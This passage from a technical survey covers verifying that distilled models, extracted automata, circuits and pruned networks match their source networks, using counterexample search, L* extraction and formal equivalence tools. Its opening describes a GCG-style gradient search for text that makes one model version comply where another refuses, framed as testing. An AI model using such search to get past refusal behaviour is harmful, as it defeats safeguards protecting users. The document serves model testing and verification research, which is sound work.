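L₁ is low when the first version is likely to begin with a refusal, and L₂ is low when the second is likely to begin by complying. At each step, PrecisionDiff adds the gradients from both versions, samples up to 512 candidate texts, and keeps the one with the lowest combined loss.

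Wang and colleagues compared this with other methods on 50 prompts, with a limit of 200 steps. The table gives the share of prompts for which each method found a disagreement.

| Search method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing (random mutation) | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| GCG on one version | 50% | 8% |
| Joint search on both versions | 72% | 68% |

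On Llama-2-7B, three methods found no disagreements, although the joint search found them for about two-thirds of the same prompts. A tester who had tried only those three might have concluded that the number format made no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the disagreements occupy a very narrow region and that scores are almost constant outside it, so a genetic algorithm has no improvement in score to follow. As a control, they ran two copies in the same format, which gave identical outputs.

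Increasing the number of steps in the joint search from 200 to 500 raised its success rate from 72% to 94% on Vicuna-7B but left it at 68% on Llama-2-7B. At 512 candidates per step, 500 steps produce 256,000 candidate texts for a single prompt.

PrecisionDiff can use gradients from both models, but a program extracted from a transformer has none. A tester could use the transformer's gradients alone to choose replacements that move the transformer away from the program's current answer, rerunning the program after each one. This should work best when replacements rarely change the program's answer.

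The choice of search algorithm can also affect the result. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) collects more than 15 text-optimisation algorithms in one framework. Some follow gradients through tokens, some optimise embeddings and convert them back to tokens, and others use only the score. Published comparisons of these algorithms are hard to interpret because researchers tested them on different models with different objectives. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 of the algorithms with the same amount of compute, some rarely used ones outperformed the current defaults. A failed search with a default algorithm is therefore weak evidence that no disagreement exists.

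Other recent tools compare language models on existing text without optimising it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) covers methods that run two models on 1,000 real user prompts and summarise how their answers differ. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automatically finds narrow contexts where one model predicts text better than another, such as the word "were" in "if you were". These methods only cover the text they are given, but the patterns they find could be good starting points for a search.

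### Building an automaton from counterexamples

In all the methods so far, the distilled model exists before the search begins, but counterexamples can also help to build it. L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a finite automaton from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits a string and the teacher reports whether it accepts the string. In an equivalence query, L* submits a complete automaton and the teacher either approves it or returns a counterexample.

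*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Answering a membership query only requires running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are hard because comparing the network with an automaton on every string is generally infeasible. The method approximates the answer by grouping the network's hidden states into a few regions. This gives a coarse automaton, called an abstraction, which is compared with the one that L* produces.

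A tiny network shows how the two parts work together. It reads a string of bits, starting with the hidden state h = 0. After each bit x it computes

h ← 0.99h + x

and it accepts the string if h ends above 1.5. It appears to accept any string with at least two ones.

L* begins by running the network on the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything. Weiss and colleagues give the teacher one accepted and one rejected string in advance, to stop it from approving an automaton as simple as this. Here the accepted string is 11, which becomes the first counterexample. L* learns from it that adding a 1 to the end of a string can reveal a hidden difference, so it now records what the network does with each string on its own and with a 1 added:

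| String | On its own | With 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | reject |
| 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | accept |
| 10 | reject | accept |
| 11 | accept | accept |
| 110 | accept | accept |
| 111 | accept | accept |

L* treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state. There are three different rows, so the new automaton has three states: A for no ones, B for one and C for two or more. The table also gives the transitions. For example, reading 0 in state B leads back to B, because the rows for 1 and 10 are the same.

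The equivalence check runs this automaton and the network side by side. It starts with every value of h in a single region. The automaton is in state A before it reads anything and in state B after reading 1, but the corresponding values of h, 0 and 1, share a region. Either the automaton or the abstraction must be wrong. Appending a 1 to each input distinguishes A from B, so the check runs the network on 1 and 11. The network rejects 1 and accepts 11, as the automaton does. The abstraction is therefore wrong, and the check splits its region between 0 and 1.

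The same thing happens with the strings 1 and 11. They lead to different states of the automaton, but their values of h, 1 and 1.99, are still in the same region. The network again agrees with the automaton, so the check splits that region near 1.5. If the network had contradicted the automaton on any of these strings, the check would have returned that string to L* as a counterexample. With three regions, no conflicts remain, and the check approves the automaton.

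But the automaton wrongly accepts the string 11 followed by 29 zeros. Each zero shrinks h by 1%, so h has fallen to about 1.487 by the end of the string, and the network rejects it. The check missed this because it explores from only one value of h in each region, so it stopped at the first zero after 11.

The hidden states of real networks contain many numbers, so Weiss and colleagues use a standard classification method to draw the boundaries between regions. Most refinements add one region, but the first is deliberately larger and can create about a thousand, which makes a small but wrong automaton less likely to pass the check.

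### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues applied the method to three networks that had each scored 100% on their training and test sets. For each network, it found strings that the network misclassified.

| Target language | Training / test strings | Example wrongly accepted | States in last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 / 2,000 | 5x.nem | 134 |
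| The digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | 20,000 / 2,000 | aca11 | 118 |
| Lists without nesting | 20,000 / 2,000 | `[S,,` | 441 |

The method took 2.3 seconds to find the counterexample 5x.nem, which has no @ sign and a nonexistent domain ending. Random sampling found no new counterexample for the email network in 400 seconds.

For the ordered-digits network, L* took 9.5 seconds to propose the automaton that describes the intended language. This automaton matched the network on all 22,000 training and test strings, so most people would have accepted it as an explanation of the network. The equivalence check took another 85 seconds to find a disagreement, so a one-minute limit would have missed it. The network accepts aca11, although the string contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

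None of the three extractions finished within 400 seconds. The last automaton for ordered digits still agreed with its network on more than 99.9% of random strings, but the one for email addresses did little better than chance on the training set. L* adds states for every irregularity in the network, so a badly trained network produces a large automaton that is hard to read. The counterexamples may then be more useful than the distilled model.

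The method also did better than sampling on a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses. With each counterexample, the automaton could handle one more level of nesting. In 400 seconds it reached eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the network's training strings. When L* used random sampling to find counterexamples, its automaton reached two levels and agreed on 87.12% of the strings.

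### Extending the method to transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that passes from one token to the next, so it's less obvious what the regions should divide. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output layer. To handle transformers that predict more than a yes or no, they also replace automata that only accept or reject with Moore machines, in which each state can have any label from a fixed set.

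The experiments used small one-layer transformers trained on seven simple languages, with three runs per language on 32-bit strings. Each transformer was trained to predict the correct machine's state after each bit. The extraction returned exactly the correct machine in 19 of the 21 runs, usually in less than a third of a second.

But an extraction can recover the correct machine for a language and still not match the transformer. One of the languages was Parity, which contains the strings with an odd number of ones. On test strings of 100 bits, the Parity transformers predicted fewer than half of the last ten states correctly and made their first mistake after about 17 bits on average. In two of the three Parity runs, the extraction still returned the correct two-state machine in under a quarter of a second. It found no counterexample because the check stopped before reaching strings long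 enough to show the failure. Across the three runs, the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions for those last ten states only 50% of the time.

The method was more informative for transformers trained only on strings in the language. Such strings never reach the "garbage state", which a machine enters once no continuation can make the string valid. For the language of strings containing only ones, the transformer got all of the last ten predictions wrong on test strings that included invalid examples. The extracted machine matched the transformer perfectly on the same strings, including its errors, and its lack of a garbage state explained them.

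Adriaensen and Maene note that a common measure, sequence accuracy, can hide this error. It counts a string as rejected once the model marks one symbol as invalid, and it ignores every later prediction. A transformer can therefore score 100% without having learned what should happen after an invalid symbol.

### Reporting a search that finds nothing

Every counterexample from these methods is real, because both models were run on the input and produced different outputs. Anyone with the two models can repeat the run. A counterexample disproves a claim of complete agreement if the input lies in the declared domain and the outputs still differ under the stated number format and hardware.

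A search that finds no disagreement proves nothing about the inputs it didn't try. In the Parity extractions, searches found no disagreement between pairs of models that disagreed about half the time on the late positions of long strings. Weiss and colleagues' check also accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, although the automaton matched the network poorly. Some pairs of models differ on inputs that no efficient search can find. If a solver covers a bounded domain completely and finds no counterexample, that does prove there are none in the domain.

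The developers can still report what they tried, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the search. The report needs to name the algorithm, the score, the starting inputs, the number of runs of each model and the rule for stopping. If possible, the developers should use several methods that would fail for different reasons, such as a gradient search and a mutation search.

Researchers can test the search by planting differences. One person alters a copy of the distilled model so that it disagrees with the original network on known inputs, and a second person runs the search without knowing what changed. The recovery rate is the share of planted differences that the search finds.

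Tian and colleagues changed 10 to 50% of a network's weights, raising or lowering each by a tenth. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, and it needed fewer runs as the share of changed weights grew (correlation about −0.97). They then pruned 13 copies of VGG-16, each in a different layer. All the copies had accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of the original's, but disagreements took much longer to find in some than in others. Search effort can therefore help rank distilled models that score equally well on a test set, as long as the search method stays the same.

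In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) planted differences between two copies of a language model by instructing one to adopt a persona. Their method samples answers from both copies. One language model proposes a description of how the answers differ, and another tests the description on new answers without being told which copy produced them. For all 36 personas, in four runs each, at least one description identified the persona. On average, 65% of the topics they tested led to a correct description.

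That recovery rate applies to differences that affect many answers, as a persona does. A method that samples a few dozen answers per topic would almost certainly miss a change that affects one prompt in a million. Planted differences should therefore resemble the errors the developers fear and vary in rarity. For the dosing program, someone could change the recommended dose for randomly chosen pairs of medicines, some common and some very rare. The developers might then report that the search found 58 of 60 changes affecting one prescription in 1,000, but only 9 of 60 affecting one in a million.

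If the search found all 60 planted differences, the developers could use the zero-failure bound to conclude with 95% confidence that the search misses at most about 5% of differences drawn in the same way. The bound doesn't cover a difference that arose during training in a form nobody thought to plant, or one that an adversary designed to defeat the search.

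## Proving agreement over a bounded set of inputs

A search that finds no disagreement between two models doesn't show that they agree on the inputs it didn't try. A formal verifier can determine whether they agree on every input in a bounded region, because it computes with the whole region instead of running the models on one input at a time. So far this works for small networks, and mostly over small regions.

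### The product network and the three verdicts

Most verifiers take one network and a question about its output. To compare two models, a developer can build a product network, which passes a shared input to both models and returns both outputs or their difference. For example, take the declared domain 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the models

source: f(x) = ReLU(2x + 1)

distilled: g(x) = ReLU(1.9x + 1)

The product network of the two models has one input, a hidden layer containing one unit from each model, and an output unit that subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. If one model has fewer layers than the other, the developer can pad it with layers that copy their inputs.

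To prove ε-equivalence, the verifier looks for a violation:

Is there an input x in this region where |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ ε?

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the two models agree on every input in the set. "Counterexample" means that they disagree on at least one input, which the verifier also returns. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or memory, or that its calculations were too coarse to decide. Deciding whether the models agree is coNP-complete in general, so "unknown" is a common verdict.

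### Encoding both models for a solver

One approach writes both models as a list of constraints and gives the list to an SMT solver. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use two variables for each hidden unit, z for its weighted sum and h for its output, and describe the ReLU as

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

For the two example models, the list contains 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the sums z₁ = 2x + 1 and z₂ = 1.9x + 1, a ReLU constraint for each sum, and the violation |h₁ − h₂| ≥ ε. With ε = 0.2, the solver finds that both sums are always positive, so h₁ − h₂ = 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. The constraints therefore can't all hold, which proves the models equivalent within a tolerance of 0.2 for all inputs from 0 to 1.

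The "or" in each ReLU's encoding makes the proof difficult, because every ReLU doubles the number of combinations the solver has to rule out. Eleftheriadis and colleagues measured the effect with the solver Z3 on a laptop. For pairs of identical networks, Z3 proved equivalence in about 25 minutes even with 5.6 million parameters in each, probably because it could match up the identical constraints. They then compared a digit classifier with ten hidden units and 7,960 parameters to a copy with one parameter changed. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the two networks' outputs stayed within a loose tolerance of each other, but it couldn't determine within ten minutes whether they were top-1 equivalent. After they changed a second parameter, Z3 reached the time limit on every equivalence relation they tried.

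They also compared networks of different shapes, trained to detect three consecutive ones in a string of ten bits. The largest pair that Z3 proved top-1 equivalent was a network with 35 hidden units and one with two hidden layers of 15 units each, and the proof took three minutes. The task has only 1,024 possible inputs, so running both networks on all of them would have been far quicker. They then tried a more practical problem, comparing versions of a lane-keeping controller saved at different points in its training. Z3 timed out on all three comparisons, which used a tolerance of 0.5.

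Counterexamples were much easier to find. For pairs of digit classifiers with up to 200 units in a layer, Z3 found a counterexample in 19 of 20 checks, taking two minutes or less each time. An SMT solver can therefore be useful for finding counterexamples even on networks where it cannot feasibly complete a proof.

Mixed-integer programming replaces the "or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the constraints are

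h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. Instead of only checking whether |f(x) − g(x)| reaches ε, the solver can also maximise it to find how far apart the models can get. Teuber and colleagues describe MILPEquiv, a tool of this kind that can find the largest radius around a data point within which two networks remain equivalent. It worked on small pairs, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLUs in total.

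Both encodings work when the two models have different shapes. They can also describe a decision tree or a simple program, because a branch such as "if x is above 5.5, answer yes" is a constraint.

### Following each linear piece

A ReLU network is linear wherever the pattern of active units stays the same. Path enumeration divides the region into pieces on which both models are linear, and compares them on each piece. To see how, change the constants in the example so that the units switch on partway through the domain:

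source: ReLU(2x − 1)

distilled: ReLU(1.9x − 1)

The first switches on at x = 0.5 and the second at x = 1/1.9, or about 0.526. This gives three pieces:

| Values of x | Source | Distilled | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.526 | 2x − 1 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 0.526 to 1 | 2x − 1 | 1.9x − 1 | 0.1 |

The largest difference anywhere is exactly 0.1. NNEquiv, which Teuber and colleagues built in 2021, can find the largest difference between networks with many inputs. It sends the whole region through the first network and splits it at each ReLU whose input can have either sign. It then sends each piece through the second network, which may split it further. On each final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same input, so a linear program can find the largest difference between them.

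The number of pieces can double at every ReLU. Similar networks also produce very thin pieces, such as the one between 0.5 and 0.526, because matching units switch on at almost the same place. Teuber and colleagues found that solvers using rounded arithmetic are unreliable on these thin pieces and may wrongly classify one as empty. NNEquiv therefore checks with exact fractions before it discards a piece. Its first version took about 15 hours on nine benchmark problems, and the researchers had to replace some exact splits with approximations to make it faster.

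### Bounding the difference

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. Layer by layer, it calculates a range for each unit that is guaranteed to contain every value the unit can take over the input region. If the range for the difference between the two models' outputs stays within the tolerance, the models are equivalent over that region. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part.

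The simplest version calculates separate ranges for the two models. In the first example, ReLU(2x + 1) lies between 1 and 3, and ReLU(1.9x + 1) lies between 1 and 2.9. Subtracting the ranges gives

f(x) − g(x) is in [1 − 2.9, 3 − 1] = [−1.9, 2]

This is correct but almost useless, because it no longer requires both models to receive the same input. It allows the source to be evaluated at x = 1 while the distilled model is evaluated at x = 0.

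Smaller pieces bring the two evaluations closer together. On a piece of width w that starts at a, the upper limit on the difference is 0.1a + 2w. This limit is largest on the last piece, where a = 1 − w, and equals 0.1 + 1.9w. With 19 equal pieces it is exactly 0.2, so the verifier can't show that the difference stays below a tolerance of 0.2. With 20 equal pieces it is 0.195, and the proof succeeds.

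Tracking the difference directly needs only one piece. Before the ReLUs, the two sums differ by 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 0.1. Both sums are positive, so the ReLUs leave the difference unchanged, and the bound is [0, 0.1]. This advantage grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of five inputs needed 20 pieces, the separate method would check 20⁵ boxes, or 3.2 million.

A better version of the separate method writes each unit's limits as formulas in x instead of fixed numbers. In this example it would also find that the difference is 0.1x. But its bounds become loose when a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, as in the second example. Over the whole domain, the tightest pair of parallel lines around ReLU(2x − 1) is x − 0.5 and x, and the tightest pair around ReLU(1.9x − 1) is 0.9x − 0.474 and 0.9x. Subtracting these shows only that the difference is between −0.5 and 0.57.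 Tracking the difference directly still gives [0, 0.1], because a ReLU can shrink the gap between two numbers but never widen or reverse it.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) applies this idea to networks with many layers. The paper compares a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. For inputs between −2 and 2, separate formulas for the two networks bound the difference in their outputs by [−21.83, 21.12]. ReluDiff, an earlier tool that tracks the difference directly, gives [−3.11, 2.56], but it uses fixed numbers instead of a formula whenever a ReLU could be on or off. NeuroDiff keeps a formula in those cases, which narrows the bound to [−1.97, 1.42]. It also represents some hidden units' differences with their own symbols. If such a symbol reaches the output by two routes with opposite signs, part of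 the error cancels, which narrows the bound in this example to [−1.65, 1.18].

VeryDiff, a later tool from Teuber and colleagues, represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. VeryDiff carries three of them through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference. Let u be the values in one layer of the source and v the values in the matching layer of the other network. If W₁ and W₂ are the next layer's weights, the new difference (leaving out the added constants) is

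W₁u − W₂v = W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. Both are small if the weights are similar. For ReLUs, VeryDiff distinguishes nine cases, depending on whether each of the two matching units is always on, always off or undecided. Six have an exact formula, and the other three need an approximation.

### Why the layers have to match

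The formula only makes sense if u and v describe corresponding units. NeuroDiff assumes that both networks have the same layout and differ only in their weights, and VeryDiff requires the same number of layers. If pruning has removed some units, zeros can replace them, so the method also works for sparse models, in which most weights are zero, as long as they keep the source's layers.

Tracking u − v, the difference between paired units, helps only if those units compute similar values, so equal layer sizes aren't enough. Shuffling a network's hidden units and rearranging the weights to match leaves its function unchanged, but u − v then compares unrelated units and the difference bounds are wide. A student network trained from scratch has the same problem, since nothing makes its tenth unit compute the same thing as the teacher's tenth unit.

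Decision trees and programs have no layers to pair with the source network's, but a tree offers another shortcut. Each leaf gives one fixed answer for a box of inputs, so comparing a tree with a network means checking, for each leaf, whether the network gives the same answer everywhere in that box. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs 1,000 such checks, and any verifier for single networks can attempt them. In practice, most trees will disagree with the network somewhere near their thresholds, because the boundaries between a network's answers rarely run exactly along the sides of a box. Developers would have to exclude a margin around the thresholds from the declared domain or accept a small difference in score there.

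### Network sizes and times

Paulsen and Wang tested NeuroDiff by comparing networks with copies whose weights had been reduced from 32 bits to 16. One set contained 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Their outputs are scores between −0.5 and 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, NeuroDiff completed every proof within the 30-minute limit. With a tolerance of 0.01, it left five tasks undecided, compared with 52 for an improved version of ReluDiff. NeuroDiff never returns a counterexample, so the networks in an undecided task may or may not agree within the tolerance.

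The largest network tested was a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 units and about four million weights. Each region contained every image obtained by changing the pixels of one reference image by a few grey levels out of 255. NeuroDiff remained effective for changes of up to 6 levels, while the improved ReluDiff began to lose effectiveness at 4. For regions in which a few pixels could take any value, NeuroDiff proved agreement in 99 of 100 tasks with 24 free pixels and 83 of 100 with 27.

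A region that lets each pixel vary by 6 grey levels either way can contain as many as 13⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁸⁷³, which is far too many to test individually. But these are at most about one in 10¹⁰¹⁵ of all possible images of that size, and they all look like the reference image. A hundred such proofs show that the compressed network is reliable near a hundred images, but they don't cover a digit written differently.

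Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with several other tools on pruned networks. Two of these tools, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, were general verifiers that received a product network. At the 2024 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool and Marabou was the fastest that runs only on CPUs. Pruning removed 5 to 30% of the units in the collision-avoidance networks, which were tested with a tolerance of 0.05. It removed 5% of the units in the digit classifier, which had two hidden layers of 100 units each and was tested with a tolerance of 1. Each query had a limit of two minutes on one processor thread.

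| Tool | Collision avoidance (306 queries): proved | Counterexamples | Digits (701 queries): proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

On the collision-avoidance queries that both it and the compared tool solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, 37 times as fast as NNEquiv, 141 times as fast as Marabou and about 7,000 times as fast as MILPEquiv. In a separate comparison on the slightly different property that NeuroDiff's code checks, VeryDiff was typically 43 times as fast as NeuroDiff on collision avoidance and 4.5 times as fast on digits.

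Tracking the difference accounts for much of this. When Teuber and colleagues switched it off, VeryDiff proved 23 of the digit queries instead of 352. The speed comparison with α,β-CROWN on digits is less reliable, because α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend 80% of its time on one preparatory step. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on digits than VeryDiff, probably because it begins with an adversarial attack. A developer would do well to run an attack first and use VeryDiff only on the queries where the attack finds no counterexample.

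Even so, VeryDiff left 287 of the 701 digit queries undecided for a network with 200 hidden units. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence verification must get faster before it can handle realistic cases. Somani has verified a circuit at the scale of GPT-2, but over a finite list of prompts instead of a continuous region.

The advantage also shrinks as the two networks differ more. On small networks that classify grains of rice, difference tracking typically made VeryDiff over 100 times as fast when the absolute weight differences totaled less than 20. The gain was much smaller for heavily pruned and retrained networks, and for networks with four hidden layers instead of two. Each layer of approximation adds some error, so the method suits wide, shallow networks better than deep ones.

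### A guarantee for confident answers

For classifiers, top-1 equivalence is usually the relation that matters, and difference tracking doesn't help prove it. VeryDiff was slightly slower with difference tracking on and proved slightly fewer top-1 queries.

Small differences between the two models' logits guarantee the same top answer only where the original network's top logit is far enough above its second-highest. But top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where that gap is almost zero, and there a tiny difference could change the top answer.

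This is the technical reason δ-top-1 equivalence leaves out inputs where the source's confidence is below δ. At δ = 0.9, the source's top logit leads every other logit by at least about 2.2. If pruning never reduces the lead by that much within the region, the proof succeeds.

The calculation is conservative because, with more than two classes, some inputs have a lead of 2.2 over every other class but still fall short of 90% confidence. With five classes, the top probability can be as low as 69%. VeryDiff checks these inputs too, so its proofs remain valid, but it sometimes finds a counterexample that the claim doesn't cover and has to keep searching.

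Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, where the hardware requires very small models. The networks had 16 inputs, five classes and two or four hidden layers. The researchers pruned 10 to 50% of the units and briefly retrained the networks. The regions were boxes extending up to three standard deviations from the average in every input, much larger than the balls around single images.

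Of 1,600 queries, 1,427 had counterexamples, which is unsurprising because pruning had reduced some networks' accuracy from 75% to below 40%. VeryDiff proved 77 of the remaining 173, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff was typically about 325 times as fast on the queries that both tools proved, of which there were at most 18. In one case, VeryDiff proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in five minutes, but without difference tracking it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes.

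Some of the proofs cover very little. For three of the networks, both tools proved equivalence only at δ = 0.9999999, a confidence that a network may rarely reach. If the source network never reaches the threshold in the region, the claim is true whatever the pruned network does. A report of δ-top-1 equivalence should therefore state what share of realistic inputs passes the threshold.

### Circuits that provably match their network

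A circuit is an easier case than a student network because it consists of the original network's own components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits that provably stay close to the original network over a continuous region of inputs.

Hadad and colleagues pair the full network with an ablated copy, in which the components outside the circuit are fixed at constant values. They call this product network a siamese encoding. Both halves receive the same input, and α,β-CROWN checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance anywhere in the region. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if it passes this check.

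A second property, patching robustness, concerns the choice of ablation values. A patching-robust circuit stays within the tolerance when the components outside it are set to the values they take on any input in the region. To check this, the encoding runs the full network on an input z, which can be anywhere in the region, and the circuit on a fixed reference input x. The components outside the circuit take their values from the run on z. The verifier then searches for a z that makes the circuit's output differ from the full network's output on x by more than the tolerance.

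The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the smaller circuit still passes a check. Hadad and colleagues ran this search twice for each set of three reference images. In the first run, the check was a proof over small regions around the three images. In the second, it only compared the outputs on the images themselves. They then used the verifier to count how many of the circuits from the second run were input-robust.

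| Task | Components in network | Circuit size, tested on images | Share that were robust | Circuit size, proved | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
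| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All of the proved circuits were guaranteed to be robust because the search accepts a removal only with a proof. The more informative results are how often the other circuits failed and how few extra components were needed to fix them, an average of three neurons for digits. But a test on three images is a weak baseline, and a search that used thousands of nearby images might have done much better.

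The shares exclude circuits for which verification was inconclusive, about 1 to 2% of circuits for the three image classifiers and 5% for TaxiNet. Each query's main search had a 45-second limit.

The search either set ablated components to zero, set them to average values, or used the full proof. Of the circuits found with zeros, 38 to 58% were patching-robust, depending on the task, compared with 33 to 63% of those found with averages. The proofs were slower here, at 90 minutes per circuit for the small photographs. Those circuits also kept about 66 of the network's 72 filters, so they simplified it very little.

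The size of the region matters just as much. In their main experiment on digits, Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.01. When they raised this to 0.05, none of the circuits tested only on images was robust, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A small circuit may therefore describe the network only very close to the images used to find it.

The relation in these proofs is also weaker than top-1 equivalence. For classifiers, it limits the change in the correct class's logit to at most 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit could satisfy this and still give a different answer if another class's logit rose enough. For digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a relation that requires the correct class to stay ahead of the original runner-up but otherwise lets its logit change freely. It doesn't cover the other eight digits.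 This relation was easier to satisfy. Among circuits tested only on images, the share that were robust rose to 73%, and the average size of the proved circuits fell from 15.8 neurons to 12.

Small circuits are easier for people to read, so Hadad and colleagues also ask when the search finds one that can't be reduced further. A search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a network outputs the exclusive-or of three components, where the first equals input x₂ and the other two both equal x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component changes the output, so the search stops with all three. Removing both copies of x₁ together would leave a single component that still matches the network exactly.

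This can't happen if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined check for inputs and ablation values has this property under two conditions. The region for the ablation values must contain the region for the inputs, and any values that two groups of components can take separately must also be possible together. The second condition is demanding, since even two neurons that always rise and fall together violate it.

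Under the same property, one can calculate a lower limit on the size of a matching circuit. If removing a group of components always breaks the match, every matching circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The lower limit is therefore the size of the smallest set that includes a member of every such group. In tests on 50 single digits, some circuits from the one-at-a-time search were as small as this limit, so no smaller circuit would have passed.

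### Real-number proofs and floating-point execution

Almost all of these proofs treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers store them in floating-point formats with limited precision and round after nearly every operation. As a result, the verifier's calculations may contain rounding errors, and the deployed models may compute something slightly different from the functions in the proof.

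Teuber and colleagues state that none of the equivalence tools available to them came with a principled argument that its verdicts hold in floating-point arithmetic. Some tools round their lower limits down and their upper limits up, which accounts for rounding in the tool's own calculations but not for rounding when the networks run. For this reason, Teuber and colleagues left out the earlier benchmarks that compare 32-bit weights with 16-bit ones, where the networks differ by about the size of rounding errors. In their tests, Marabou also returned 13 false counterexamples on queries that all the other tools had proved, which Teuber and colleagues reported to its developers as a possible bug. False counterexamples are easy to catch by running the networks, but there is no equally easy check for false proofs.

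LeanCert, a library for the programming language and proof checker Lean, closes the first gap with a machine-checked theorem. Its *Verified Model Distillation / Equivalence Checking* calculates output ranges for a teacher and a student, subtracts them, and tests whether the result lies between −ε and ε. The theorem guarantees that if the test succeeds, the networks' corresponding outputs differ by at most ε for every real input in the domain. Lean has checked the whole proof, including the rounding in the range calculation, so users don't have to trust a large and complicated verifier.

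LeanCert uses the simple method with separate ranges, so the teacher and the student can have different numbers of layers, but the bounds are wide. For the first example, it would get about [−1.9, 2], and a user would have to split the domain into about 20 pieces to prove a tolerance of 0.2. The theorem also describes the networks' outputs in real arithmetic, so the second gap remains.

The same example shows how the second gap can make a true claim false. In real arithmetic, the two models never differ by more than 0.1, so a proof with ε = 0.105 is correct. If the models run in BF16, however, 1.9 becomes 1.8984375, and outputs between 2 and 4 round to multiples of 1/64. At x = 255/256, the source's exact output is 2.9921875, which rounds to 3. The distilled model's output rounds to 2.890625, so the two differ by 0.109, which is more than ε.

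For a small model, a developer can allow for rounding error by hand. In BF16, rounding changes the source's output by at most 0.008 and the distilled model's by at most 0.014. This raises a real-number bound of 0.1 to about 0.122 on the hardware, which still proves agreement within ε = 0.2 but not within ε = 0.105. In a deep network, the worst-case allowance grows with every layer and may soon exceed any useful tolerance.

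Top-1 claims need a similar allowance for rounding. A standard proof shows only that the distilled model's top logit is at least as high as the others, and rounding can reverse a lead of 0.00001. The earlier experiments with BF16 and FP16 showed that leads this small occur in language models and that rounding changes the models' answers as a result. A developer can have the verifier prove that the distilled model's lead is large enough to cover the rounding in both models. For networks that use integer arithmetic, a verifier can instead model the integer operations directly. Teuber and colleagues mention one such tool, QEBVerif, which is sound and complete but works only for quantised networks.

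## Translating a network exactly and then simplifying it

The methods so far start with two finished models and look for differences between them. A developer can instead derive the distilled model from the original network through a series of rewrites, each of which provably leaves the function unchanged. The two models are then equivalent by construction, so nobody has to compare them.

One such rewrite moves a constant through a ReLU:

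c · ReLU(x) = ReLU(c · x), if c ≥ 0

The condition is necessary because for c = −1 and x = 1, the left side is −1 and the right side is 0. When the condition holds, the rewrite is valid for every real x, including values that no test would reach. Exact equality is also transitive, so a developer can chain thousands of rewrites without accumulating error. The hardness results still hold, but they apply to comparing two arbitrary networks, and here the developer knows how one network came from the other.

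### A decision tree for exclusive-or

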